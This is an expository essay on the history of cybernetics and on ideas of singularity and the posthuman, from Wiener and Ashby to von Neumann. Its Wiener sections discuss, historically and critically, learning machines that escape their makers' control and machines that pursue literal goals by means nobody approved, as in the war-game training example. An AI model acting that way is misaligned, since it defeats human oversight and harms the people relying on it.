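# The technological singularity and the posthuman in cybernetic thought

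## What cybernetics was, and what "singularity" and "posthuman" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technical progress, usually the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world so much that earlier ways of understanding human affairs stop working. "Posthuman" is a looser word for whatever comes after the human being as we know it. It can mean remade people, a machine successor, or only a new idea of what a human is. Writers on both subjects often trace them to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener presented under that name in 1948.

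### From gunnery to the steersman

Cybernetics grew out of a wartime problem in gunnery. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that aeroplanes had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. A pilot under fire swerves, but he cannot swerve freely. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to alter its course, and a man under strain tends to fly as he was trained. His past path therefore gives some statistical evidence about his future one. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow looked for a way to predict the plane's position from its past positions with the smallest possible average squared error.

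Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor project was not a success, and Wiener concedes that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify a special device for predicting curved flight, though the mathematics found other uses. But the project had a lasting effect on how Wiener and Bigelow thought about people. The gun-pointer and the pilot were both parts of the system, and an engineer had to describe them in the same terms as the gun. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that people guide their own movements by feedback. Someone picking up a pencil reduces, from moment to moment, the amount by which he has not yet picked it up, rather than commanding one muscle after another.

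This guess about nerves could be tested. Engineers knew that a control loop that corrects too strongly will overshoot back and forth by larger and larger amounts until it oscillates wildly. If the nervous system works through such loops, some patients' hands should do the same. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist then at Harvard, whether such a condition existed, and he answered at once that it did. Doctors call it purpose tremor and often find it after injury to the cerebellum. The patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth.

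Wiener and Rosenblueth later found stronger evidence than a resemblance between symptoms. They made a cat's thigh muscle contract rhythmically and used engineers' methods for analyzing oscillating machinery to predict a rate of about 13.9 contractions per second. Most of the observed rates were between 12 and 17, with a full range of 7 to 30. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but he and Rosenblueth held the work back until they could repeat it.

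*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition, and argued that all such behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to reach, even though its maker had a purpose. Scientists had come to distrust talk of purpose because it seemed to involve a cause lying in the future. Under the new definition, the cause is the present gap between the object and its goal.

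Also in 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". A nerve cell either fires or stays at rest, and it fires when enough signals reach it within a short interval. McCulloch and Pitts could therefore treat a net of nerve cells as a switching circuit and analyse it with mathematical logic. When Wiener showed Pitts some modern vacuum tubes, both saw that engineers could build equivalents of these nets in metal. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that people often date the field's birth to these two papers.

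From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation brought the circle together for a series of conferences in New York. About twenty people met for two days at a time to share informal papers and meals. Psychologists and anthropologists soon joined the mathematicians, engineers and physiologists. Among them were Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, who urged Wiener to apply his methods to social problems. Wiener declined because he thought good statistics need long runs under constant conditions, and he saw little use in lumping together the economics of steel before and after the Bessemer process. His objection is relevant to every later attempt to derive a law of growth from human history.

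Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" in 1947, from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the root of "governor". Wiener (1950) acknowledges in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the physicist Ampère had used the word for political science more than a century earlier. He wrote the book for the general public and also used it to warn about the new machines.

### Feedback, homeostasis, information and entropy

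A household thermostat works by negative feedback. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat increases the flow of fuel; when the room is warmer, it cuts the flow. The correction always opposes the deviation. Wiener gives the algebra for a general case. Suppose a motor multiplies its input by A, and the designer subtracts λ times the output from the incoming signal. The output is then

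A / (1 + λA)

times the original input. Take λ = 1 and let the motor lose half its strength, so that A drops from 100 to 50. The overall figure only moves from 0.990 to 0.980. This is the main attraction of negative feedback: performance stays nearly the same while the load or the machinery changes. With A as a plain number the formula leaves out delay, and delay is what makes a badly designed thermostat swing the house between too hot and too cold.

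A familiar example of positive feedback is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. Sound from the loudspeaker enters the microphone, the amplifier strengthens it, and it comes round again. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished positive from negative feedback by the sign of the returning signal. In positive feedback it has the same sign as the original, so it adds to the original instead of correcting it. How loud the sound gets depends on how much of it returns on each trip round the loop. If half returns, the total settles at twice the original (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If nine tenths returns, the total settles at ten times the original. If all of it or more returns, the total grows without limit and the loudspeaker howls.

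Even the howl stops getting louder, because every amplifier has limited power. Wiener describes the general case, in which an amplifier's gain falls as an oscillation builds up, until the system reaches a steady level. Disputes about runaway machine intelligence are largely about how large a share each round returns and how high the ceiling is.

Homeostasis is negative feedback that keeps an organism alive. Wiener observes that a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. The body must also keep blood pressure, acidity, calcium and waste products within limits, and he compares the mechanisms that do this to the thermostats and governors of a great chemical plant. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later extended this idea to the brain in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

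Information travels round all these loops. The same message can be sent as an electric current, the movement of a rod or a train of nerve impulses, and for control the carrier makes no difference as long as the message arrives in time and undamaged. Wiener, the engineer Claude Shannon and the statistician R. A. Fisher each found a way to measure information at about the same time. The unit is one decision between two equally probable alternatives, so three decisions pick out one item from eight, and a message that could only have read one way carries no information. Wiener also drew a philosophical conclusion: "Information is information, not matter or energy." People who believe that a mind could move from a brain to a computer have relied heavily on this independence of message and carrier. They must also assume that a person is the same kind of thing as a message, which information theory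 does not show.

Entropy measures the disorder in a system, and Wiener treats information as its negative, a measure of organisation. In a closed system entropy tends to rise and distinctions fade, as when hot and cold water mix and become lukewarm. Life occupies what Wiener calls local enclaves, where order increases for a time while the universe as a whole becomes more disordered. He concedes in a footnote that some people doubt whether entropy and biological disorganisation are the same quantity, but he postpones his answer.

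Steve Heims, in his introduction to a later edition of Wiener's book, criticises Wiener because he tended to see positive feedback as merely disruptive. In Heims's judgement, Ilya Prigogine and his co-workers in Belgium later made a convincing case that systems far from equilibrium can move further from it and settle into new patterns that are more complex and still stable. Singularity theorists likewise expect a runaway feedback loop to build something.

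### One description for organisms and machines

All this rests on the working assumption that organisms and machines can both be described in terms of messages, feedback and goals. Wiener took this assumption far. He writes that when he gives an order, he is aware of the order going out and of a signal of compliance coming back, and that it makes no great difference to him whether a person or a machine was in between.

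Pickering writes that the 1943 paper "erased the difference" between machines, animals and humans. He is right about outward behaviour, but Rosenblueth and colleagues list deep differences in internal structure, beginning with materials, protein in organisms and metal in machines. Machines of the day got their flexibility from speed, running at a million or more cycles per second, while the fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses per second. Organisms got theirs from the number of their parts. One human eye has about 6.5 million cones, while a television receiver has the equivalent of one. The three men wrote that whether the same methods should always be used for machines and organisms may depend on whether one group has a unique quality that the other lacks. No such quality had appeared "so far", they added, a qualification that later writers often dropped.

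### "Singularity"

The oldest sense of "singularity" is mathematical. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes it as a point where the graph of an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. For example, 1 divided by the number of years left before some date is 1 a year ahead, 12 a month ahead and 365 a day ahead, and it has no finite value on the date itself. Exponential growth, such as a population that doubles every thirty years, stays finite at every date, however steep it looks. The best-known example of a singularity in this sense comes from the Austrian-American cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who in 1960, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

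Other people use "singularity" to mean runaway growth in machine intelligence, which doesn't have to become infinite. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the term popular, saw the singularity mainly as a limit of prediction, since people cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outside observer can see. He thinks the word came from black holes and not from mathematics. The two origins are hard to separate, because the centre of a black hole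 is a singularity in the mathematical sense that the equations go to infinity there.

Eden also maintains that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This describes Vinge well but fits the older material less well. Von Foerster's equation counts people, regardless of their intelligence. Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken in conversation of an "essential singularity in the history of the race", but the widely quoted sentence does not mention machine minds. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a powerful critic, accepts the acceleration and also expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones in the growth of complexity. Evidence for a singularity in one sense is therefore not evidence for a singularity in the others.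 A steep rise in computing power does not show that machines will redesign themselves, and the world can become unpredictable without either.

### "Posthuman"

Much of the ambiguity of "posthuman" comes from the same literature. Eden complains that the press confuses two scenarios, one in which artificial intelligence overtakes people and one in which people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. The confusion matters because writers usually present the first as a catastrophe and the second as a deliverance. Vinge's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", does not make clear which he means.

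In the popular sense, a posthuman is a human remade by technology. The best-known champion of this idea is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to people who have overcome disease and ageing. Transhumanists, who hold that people may and should exceed their present limits through technology, generally use the word in this sense.

"Posthuman" can also refer to a successor to humans, or to a larger system that includes people as parts. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, gave the version closest to cybernetics in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He argued that evolution advances when several systems come under a new, higher level of control. He called this step the metasystem transition and expected humans to go through another one.

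Literary scholars and philosophers usually use "posthuman" differently, to mean the end of the humanist picture of "man" as a separate and self-governing individual. The best-known statement of this view is N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), and Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) prepared the way for it. The view has affinities with second-order cybernetics, which counts the observer as part of the system observed. In this sense, a person can already be posthuman without an implant or a computer.

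### Chronology

| Year | Name | Work or event |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Rosenblueth and colleagues | "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" |
| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts | "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" |
| 1946–1953 | Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation | Conferences on cybernetics |
| 1948 | Wiener | *Cybernetics* |
| 1950 | Wiener | *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1952 | Ashby | *Design for a Brain* |
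| 1958 | Ulam | Report of von Neumann's remark on a "singularity" |
| 1960 | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" |
| 1965 | Good | "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" |
| 1977 | Turchin | *The Phenomenon of Science* |
| 1985 | Haraway | "A Cyborg Manifesto" |
| 1993 | Vinge | "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1999 | Hayles | *How We Became Posthuman* |
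| 2005 | Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2016 | Eden | *The Singularity Controversy* |
| 2026 | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | The "doomsday" of their 1960 title, 13 November |

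## Norbert Wiener: machines that outrun their makers

Norbert Wiener's remarks on Samuel Butler show that he was more worried about machines in 1960 than a few years earlier. Butler, an English novelist, had imagined in *Erewhon* (1872) that machines might conquer mankind by using people as their organs. In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's day understood how automata behave. He also thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned. By 1960 a computer had learned to beat its own programmer at checkers, and Wiener was writing that the catastrophe Butler imagined comes nearer as machines operate at higher levels.

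### The checkers player

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so they can always step in and change its course. He replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He conceded that people can perhaps eventually understand everything their machines do, but warned that this might take years or generations, and by then the machine will have finished its task.

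Wiener's main example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he explains that such a program scores every legal move at each turn by adding up features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, which Wiener mentions, a hypothetical move worth 2 units of command scores 18, while another worth 3 units of mobility and 2 pieces scores 20, so the program plays the second.

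If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. Samuel's program also reviewed its past games and looked for weights that gave higher scores to positions from won games. If the weights moved to 10, 3 and 2, the two invented moves would score 20 and 13, and the program would now play the first.

After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program was markedly better at checkers than Samuel, who had written it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the completely effective control of their maker. The case supports a weaker conclusion, because Samuel could no longer foresee the program's play but could still switch the computer off. Wiener also reports that Samuel was no checkers expert to begin with, and that he could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Still, the program won rather consistently for a considerable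 period, which could hardly have happened if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits. This is enough to refute the man in the street, though checkers is a narrow domain.

Wiener compared the program's two kinds of activity to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's logical types, which distinguish classes of things from classes of classes, and so on. A chess player thinks about tactics, then about strategy, then about the considerations behind the strategy, then about how far back past games are still relevant. Each level requires studying more of the past than the one below it. A program with fixed weights works at the lowest level, and one that revises its weights works at the second.

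Russell ruled out statements about all types at once as meaningless, because they lead to paradoxes. Wiener likewise thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at every level. He saw no definite limit to the level machines might reach, but he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising.

### Understanding that comes too late

Each added level makes it harder for the designer and the operator to follow how a machine reaches its conclusions. Wiener applies his older idea that people act by feedback. The designer and operator need a means of changing the machine's course, and they must also know in time that they should use it. Wiener compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position.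 Like the patient's healthy muscles, an off switch is no help to someone who does not know when to use it.

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell that stops it. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell, he might have drowned before finding it. Neither the broom nor the bottle factory in Wiener's next example is clever. The factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

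If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, six months of delay leaves about 1.8 million unsold bottles. The damage is the rate of the error multiplied by the delay. This is why Wiener wants human understanding to develop in step with the performance of the machine. It is also why his argument applies to a fast machine with the wrong instructions, even if the machine is no more intelligent than people.

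Wiener's argument is stronger when the action is over before anyone can look, or when nobody can undo it. He briefly gives the example of a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. The factory is a weaker example because an owner can walk into the warehouse and count the stock.

Wiener thought the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever is faster. In the growth of science, the human is the faster partner, since fifty years of science are like one day in a person's life. A scientist can therefore judge only in part whether his work serves the ends he cares about. Wiener concluded that rushing to use new powers is not always an improvement, even for someone who believes that incomplete knowledge is better than none.

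### Getting what one asked for

Wiener also feared how machines would pursue the goals people gave them. His favourite illustration was W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a dried paw grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200, and soon afterwards a man from the factory brings him that sum as consolation for the death of his son, who has been killed in the machinery. The parents wish their son back, something knocks at the door, and the last wish is for the ghost to go away. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it grants wishes literally, and he expected automation to carry out instructions in the same way, even if it could learn. Someone who wishes for the money without specifying that the son must live will get it whether or not the son survives.

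The use of learning machines in war troubled Wiener most. He thought it likely that they would be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to be trained on war games, in which people write the rules for victory. If those rules differ from what a country really wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. Wiener therefore warned that we must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

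He also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be subservient but intelligent enough to help, yet a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them.

This danger differs from that of the Monkey's Paw, which does harm by obeying too exactly. Wiener had distinguished the two in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. There, a decision machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, like the paw, while one that can learn is like the djinnee in the bottle from the *Arabian Nights* and need not make the decisions its owners would have made. A learning machine could pose both dangers if it kept to its goal literally but found means that nobody would have approved. The slave comparison assumes more, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener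 does not show that a machine would acquire any.

Wiener did not think ordinary safety engineering would be enough. A failsafe device makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He accepted that such devices help against a danger engineers already understand, but thought they had very little value against one nobody has recognised. He preferred to keep a person in the loop who could compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over control.

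### Machines that copy themselves

The golem in the title of *God and Golem, Inc.* is the clay figure that, in legend, Rabbi Löw of Prague brought to life. The book grew out of lectures on cybernetics and religion and discusses machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and cooperation between people and machines. Wiener reads the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* as games between God and the Devil, whom God created, and asks whether a creator can play a serious game with something he has made. Samuel's losses to his own checkers program suggest that a limited creator can.

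To explain how machines can reproduce, Wiener defines a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. On this definition, two machines count as copies if they respond the same way to every input, even if they look nothing alike. He proposes to copy an unknown machine, the "black box", with a "white box" made of standard circuits whose outputs can be added together in any proportions.

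Both boxes receive the same random electrical noise. Noise is useful here because any message of finite length has some small chance of turning up in it, so a machine's response to noise reveals how it would respond to anything else. The standard circuits have a further property. When two different circuits receive the noise, the product of their outputs averages zero over time, while the output of any one circuit multiplied by itself averages 1. Suppose the black box happens to behave like three parts of circuit D₁ and two parts of circuit D₂. Multiply its output by that of D₁ and take the average:

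average of (3D₁ + 2D₂) × D₁ = 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3

The result is the proportion of D₁ that the copy needs, and the same step with D₂ gives 2. The apparatus can use each average to set a control knob in the white box automatically. Once all the knobs are set, the white box matches the black box's behavior as closely as the number of circuits and the precision of the engineering allow.

Copying is never exact, and a copy can serve as the original for the next one, so variations are inherited. Wiener points out that this heredity and variation give machines a basis for evolution by natural selection. Nothing in the scheme makes a copy better than its original. It also needs a supply of unset white boxes, which serve the same role as the nutrient fluid around a gene. Wiener offers the scheme only as an existence proof and says that living things certainly do not reproduce this way.

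### The work that belongs to people

Wiener wanted to give computers the tasks that suit them and leave the rest to people. Computers were faster and more uniform than the brain, but the brain could work with vague ideas, as it does in poems, novels and paintings. The computers of his day could hardly program themselves to do this. A machine can learn only where there is a clear test of success. Without one, its task is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

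Translation was his main example of mixed work. One test is to have a machine translate an English text into Danish and a second machine translate it back, then check that the result is recognisably the same. But passing this test does not make a translation good, and Wiener doubted that linguists would produce adequate formal rules in the foreseeable future. He proposed that an expert translator teach the machine by exercises and choose among the alternatives it offers for each sentence. Later, the machine might need only an occasional refresher course. He was stricter about medicine, warning that a machine that completed diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths.

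Wiener did not object to joining machines to bodies. He belonged to a group that worked on artificial limbs, and he describes a hand controlled by the electrical activity of muscles left in the forearm. Pressure gauges in the fingers could drive vibrators on the skin of the stump, so that the wearer might learn to feel with the hand. Wiener extended the idea to organs that people have never had, such as a ship's propeller, which serves people as flukes serve a dolphin.

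Wiener scorned "gadget worshipers", who admire machines because they never talk back. He suspected that many of them also wanted to escape responsibility, as members of a firing squad do when some of their rifles hold blanks. This was an old concern of his. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would forecast public behaviour and run the state. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that some people would use it to control the others, or would govern by methods as mechanical as if a machine had devised them. He considered an army or corporation that uses people as cogs to be a machine already.

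### Local order and the telegraphed man

These warnings rest on a picture of life as a local enclave of order in a universe that is running down. Wiener uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper invented by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, to show what keeps such an enclave going. The demon stands at the doors of a box of gas, letting fast molecules out through one and slow molecules out through another. This creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine forever, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But the demon needs light to see the molecules. In a closed box, the light and the gas eventually reach the same temperature, and he can no longer see them. He can keep working only if light of a different temperature comes in from outside.

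The earth receives light from a sun at many thousands of degrees, so a tree can use sunlight to build up order. Machines with sense organs and feedback also make small zones of order, and Wiener thought that whether to call them alive was a question of words. None of this order lasts. He called human beings "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet" and hoped they would go down with dignity.

Wiener saw a person as a pattern that maintains itself for a time. Food and air become flesh and then leave the body, and experiments with tagged elements had found that every part of the body replaces its matter faster than biologists had long thought possible. Wiener concluded that physical identity cannot lie in the matter. He compared a person to a whirlpool in a river, and to a flame rather than a stone. In his view, an organism remains the same individual through a certain continuity of process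 and its memory of its own past development.

He then argued that a pattern is a message and can be transmitted. In principle, an instrument might record the whole pattern of a man, including his brain with its memories and connections. A receiver elsewhere would then rebuild him from other matter, able to continue the processes already under way. The obstacles are enormous. The hereditary information in a single germ cell already exceeds the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A probe passing through every part of the body would tend to destroy tissue along the way, and slowing the body enough to keep it stable would usually kill it. Wiener nevertheless considered these difficulties technical.

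He accepted that one individual could also become two. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a frog's egg, each may grow into a complete frog. Wiener saw no reason why a mind could not similarly split into two that share a past and grow steadily more different. He conceded that this rules out the absolute identity that the Church ascribes to the soul, but he did not ask which of the two, if either, would be the original person.

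Wiener points to the butterfly in its pupa to show that a living thing can survive radical reconstruction. The example is a poor one because he argues earlier in the same book that metamorphosis rebuilds an insect too thoroughly for much memory to survive, and he considers memory part of what makes an individual.

Wiener used the idea of telegraphing a man to show that sending information can often replace moving bodies, as when an architect in Europe supervises a building in America by facsimile and telephone. He was not offering a way to escape death. In 1964 he returned to the idea and said it might stay impracticable for as long as the human race exists, though it was not inconceivable. He thought it quite realisable for simple machines, since his copying scheme does this.

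### No runaway, no date, no successor

By 1964 Wiener had described several elements of runaway machine improvement: a program that improves with experience, machines that copy themselves with variations, and no definite limit on the level at which machines might work. He never combined them into a process in which each machine designs a better one. Samuel's program adjusted the weights in a scoring rule, but its set of features stayed fixed. Wiener also estimated that a computer with powers comparable to the brain's would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper.

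Wiener also set no date. Friends of his expected master-level chess machines within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own forecast because he was no chess expert. He thought the pace of change over the previous four centuries had no parallel in earlier history. Others later fitted curves to such acceleration, but Wiener took it as a reason to distrust lessons from the past. He had long objected to statistics gathered under changing conditions, and his objection had hardened by 1964, when he called precise formulas for the vague quantities of economics "a sham and a waste of time".

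In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener writes that people have changed their environment so radically that they must now modify themselves to live in it. His example is a New Hampshire farm that can never again be as self-contained as it was in 1800, and he mentions no change to the body or the brain, though the sentence alone could be read as a call to remake the species. Elsewhere he takes it for granted that any sensible man puts human purposes first in dealings with machines.

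At a dinner with doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, Wiener heard them discuss whether medicine might one day postpone old age indefinitely. He could not dismiss the idea, and it terrified him. He thought dependents would come to outnumber the people who supported them, and the living would owe so much to the men of the past that they could not face new problems. Since no society could prolong every life, doctors would have to decide when almost every patient should die, and patients might come to see each doctor as their eventual executioner.

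## Ashby, von Neumann and Good: machines that improve on their designers

Samuel's checkers program, which Wiener wrote about, beat its maker. Some years before Wiener wrote, Ashby had argued in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" that this was possible in principle. He was also answering an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that a machine can do so if its designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The design then comes from both the designer and the environment.

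Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, went further and claimed that people of average ability could start work at once on a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. He thought they needed one because "we have built a civilization beyond our understanding." He did not expect a genius to solve its problems, since intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ over 200. He compared the task to increasing physical power. The Romans, he supposed, may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when James Watt turned to the power in nature. A modern workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, and his machines supply a thousand, ten thousand times as much. Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. The figure is rhetorical, because an IQ ranks a person within a population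 and does not measure a quantity like power.

Ashby had in mind a separate machine that finds the answers. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart later applied the idea to tools that help people think, which is the usual meaning of "intelligence amplification" today.

### Selecting the answer

Ashby treated intelligence as selection. Ideas are easy to generate, he argued, because any long enough random sequence contains every answer. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 yes-or-no choices can pick out one. Ashby calculated that colliding air molecules, if we read their left and right turns as a code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second in every cubic centimetre. A child who doodles it is not yet a mathematician, because he will just as readily doodle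 a version that ends in 2. As he learns, he stops producing the false versions.

Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He answered that a medieval engineer could have made the same objection about power, since no machine gives out more work than someone puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running. This breaks no law of physics because the process has two stages. The stoker's muscles move the coal, and the coal turns the wheels.

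Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000. His choice has led her to make a 15.6-bit selection, since 50,000 is about 2 to the power 15.6.

But somebody had to compile the directory. The secretary draws on its information as a stoker draws on coal, and without it she could only guess. Similarly, in Ashby's 1952 answer, the environment supplied what the designer did not know.

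To do without a secretary, Ashby proposed a tester connected to the system that has the problem. The designer builds the tester to come to rest only when it receives a signal that the desired condition holds. Until then, it keeps sending random changes into the system. The two can come to rest only together, so if they do, they have reached a solution.

Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes that acted on one another and four needles meant to stay steady in the middle. A bystander could set the connections any way he liked. If the needles strayed, the machine tried other settings until they settled, drawing on a stock of about 300,000 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had not worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

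Ashby wanted machines to solve much larger problems than stabilising four needles. As a sample problem he asked for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A harsh police state might satisfy all three conditions. Wiener's worry about wishes being granted too literally applies here, because the tester checks only what the designer thought to specify.

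### Enough variety, but too long a search

In the same year Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can do, whether it is a brain or a machine. Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome. Three responses can bring at most three disturbances to it, so the regulator must put up with at least 12 / 3 = 4 different outcomes. In general,

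number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to hold the outcome to a single value. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating will fail in a heat wave, however well its maker designed it. The law allows a machine to outdo its designer, since a random source can supply far more variety than any designer could list, but the machine must also find the right response in time.

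Ashby saw that this was the most serious objection to his scheme. He illustrated it with a chessboard that has ten men on each side, each with about six possible moves. He counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and 6⁴⁰ for two moves by each player, which would take a machine checking a million a second nearly a billion billion years. He was wrong about chess, because a player moves only one man at a time. There are about 60 choices per turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, sequences, which the same machine would finish in 13 seconds. Ashby's figure would be right for a game in which all the men move at once, and his economic problems are like that, because a planner has to set many quantities together.

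For the general case he imagined a problem with 1,000 components and 100 possibilities for each. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. At one a second this is about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a machine a million million times faster would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day. The shortest possible search, in which every test rules out half the remaining combinations, takes about 6,644 tests.

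The difficulty of the search therefore depends on how much structure the problem has, and Ashby pointed out that real problems nearly always have some. When a small change in a design changes its performance only slightly, as often happens with aircraft, the solver can follow the improvements instead of trying every design. But in chess, moving a rook by one square can transform a position, so Ashby thought the game was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

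Past experience also shortens a search. If 40 of the 144 squares on a board are solutions and are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 tries to hit one. If he knows they lie in certain quarters of the board, he needs no more than about 2.4.

Another remedy is to search a model instead of the world. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams used Newton's laws to find Neptune with pencil and paper in months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. But nobody had anything comparable to those laws for a society that Ashby described as beyond our understanding. Without a good model, his machine would have to try out its random changes on real people.

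Ashby had reason to think that social and economic systems divide, at least for a time, into parts that a solver can treat separately, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question. His own examples raise doubts, because the best wage for skilled workers may well depend on how much a country invests in heavy industry. He concluded only that a huge upper limit on the search time does not discredit the method. He was right, but an amplifier might still never solve the problems he wanted it for.

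### Von Neumann's threshold

Ashby's kind of amplifier finds solutions but does not build another amplifier. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when machines build other machines. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* dates his general theory to five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited for publication in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

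In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann starts from two observations that both seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it as well as rules for putting it together, so complexity seems bound to fall from each generation to the next. Yet living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and simple organisms have evolved into far more complicated ones.

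Von Neumann looked for the answer in imaginary machines because he thought nobody understood organisms well enough. He pictured a container in which an unlimited supply of simple parts floated. They included girders, a "muscle" that contracted, devices that joined or separated parts, and others that passed on signals as nerve cells do. A machine made of these parts could catch others as they drifted by and assemble them. The choice of parts matters because reproduction needs no explanation if each part is as capable as an organism, while a theorist who starts from atoms gets bogged down in chemistry.

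A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself inside itself, which would have to include the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description in two ways. One device, the constructor, builds whatever a description specifies. A second device, the copier, duplicates a description without following it. Given a description of both devices, the constructor builds a new pair. The copier then duplicates the description, and the new pair receives the duplicate, so it can repeat the process.

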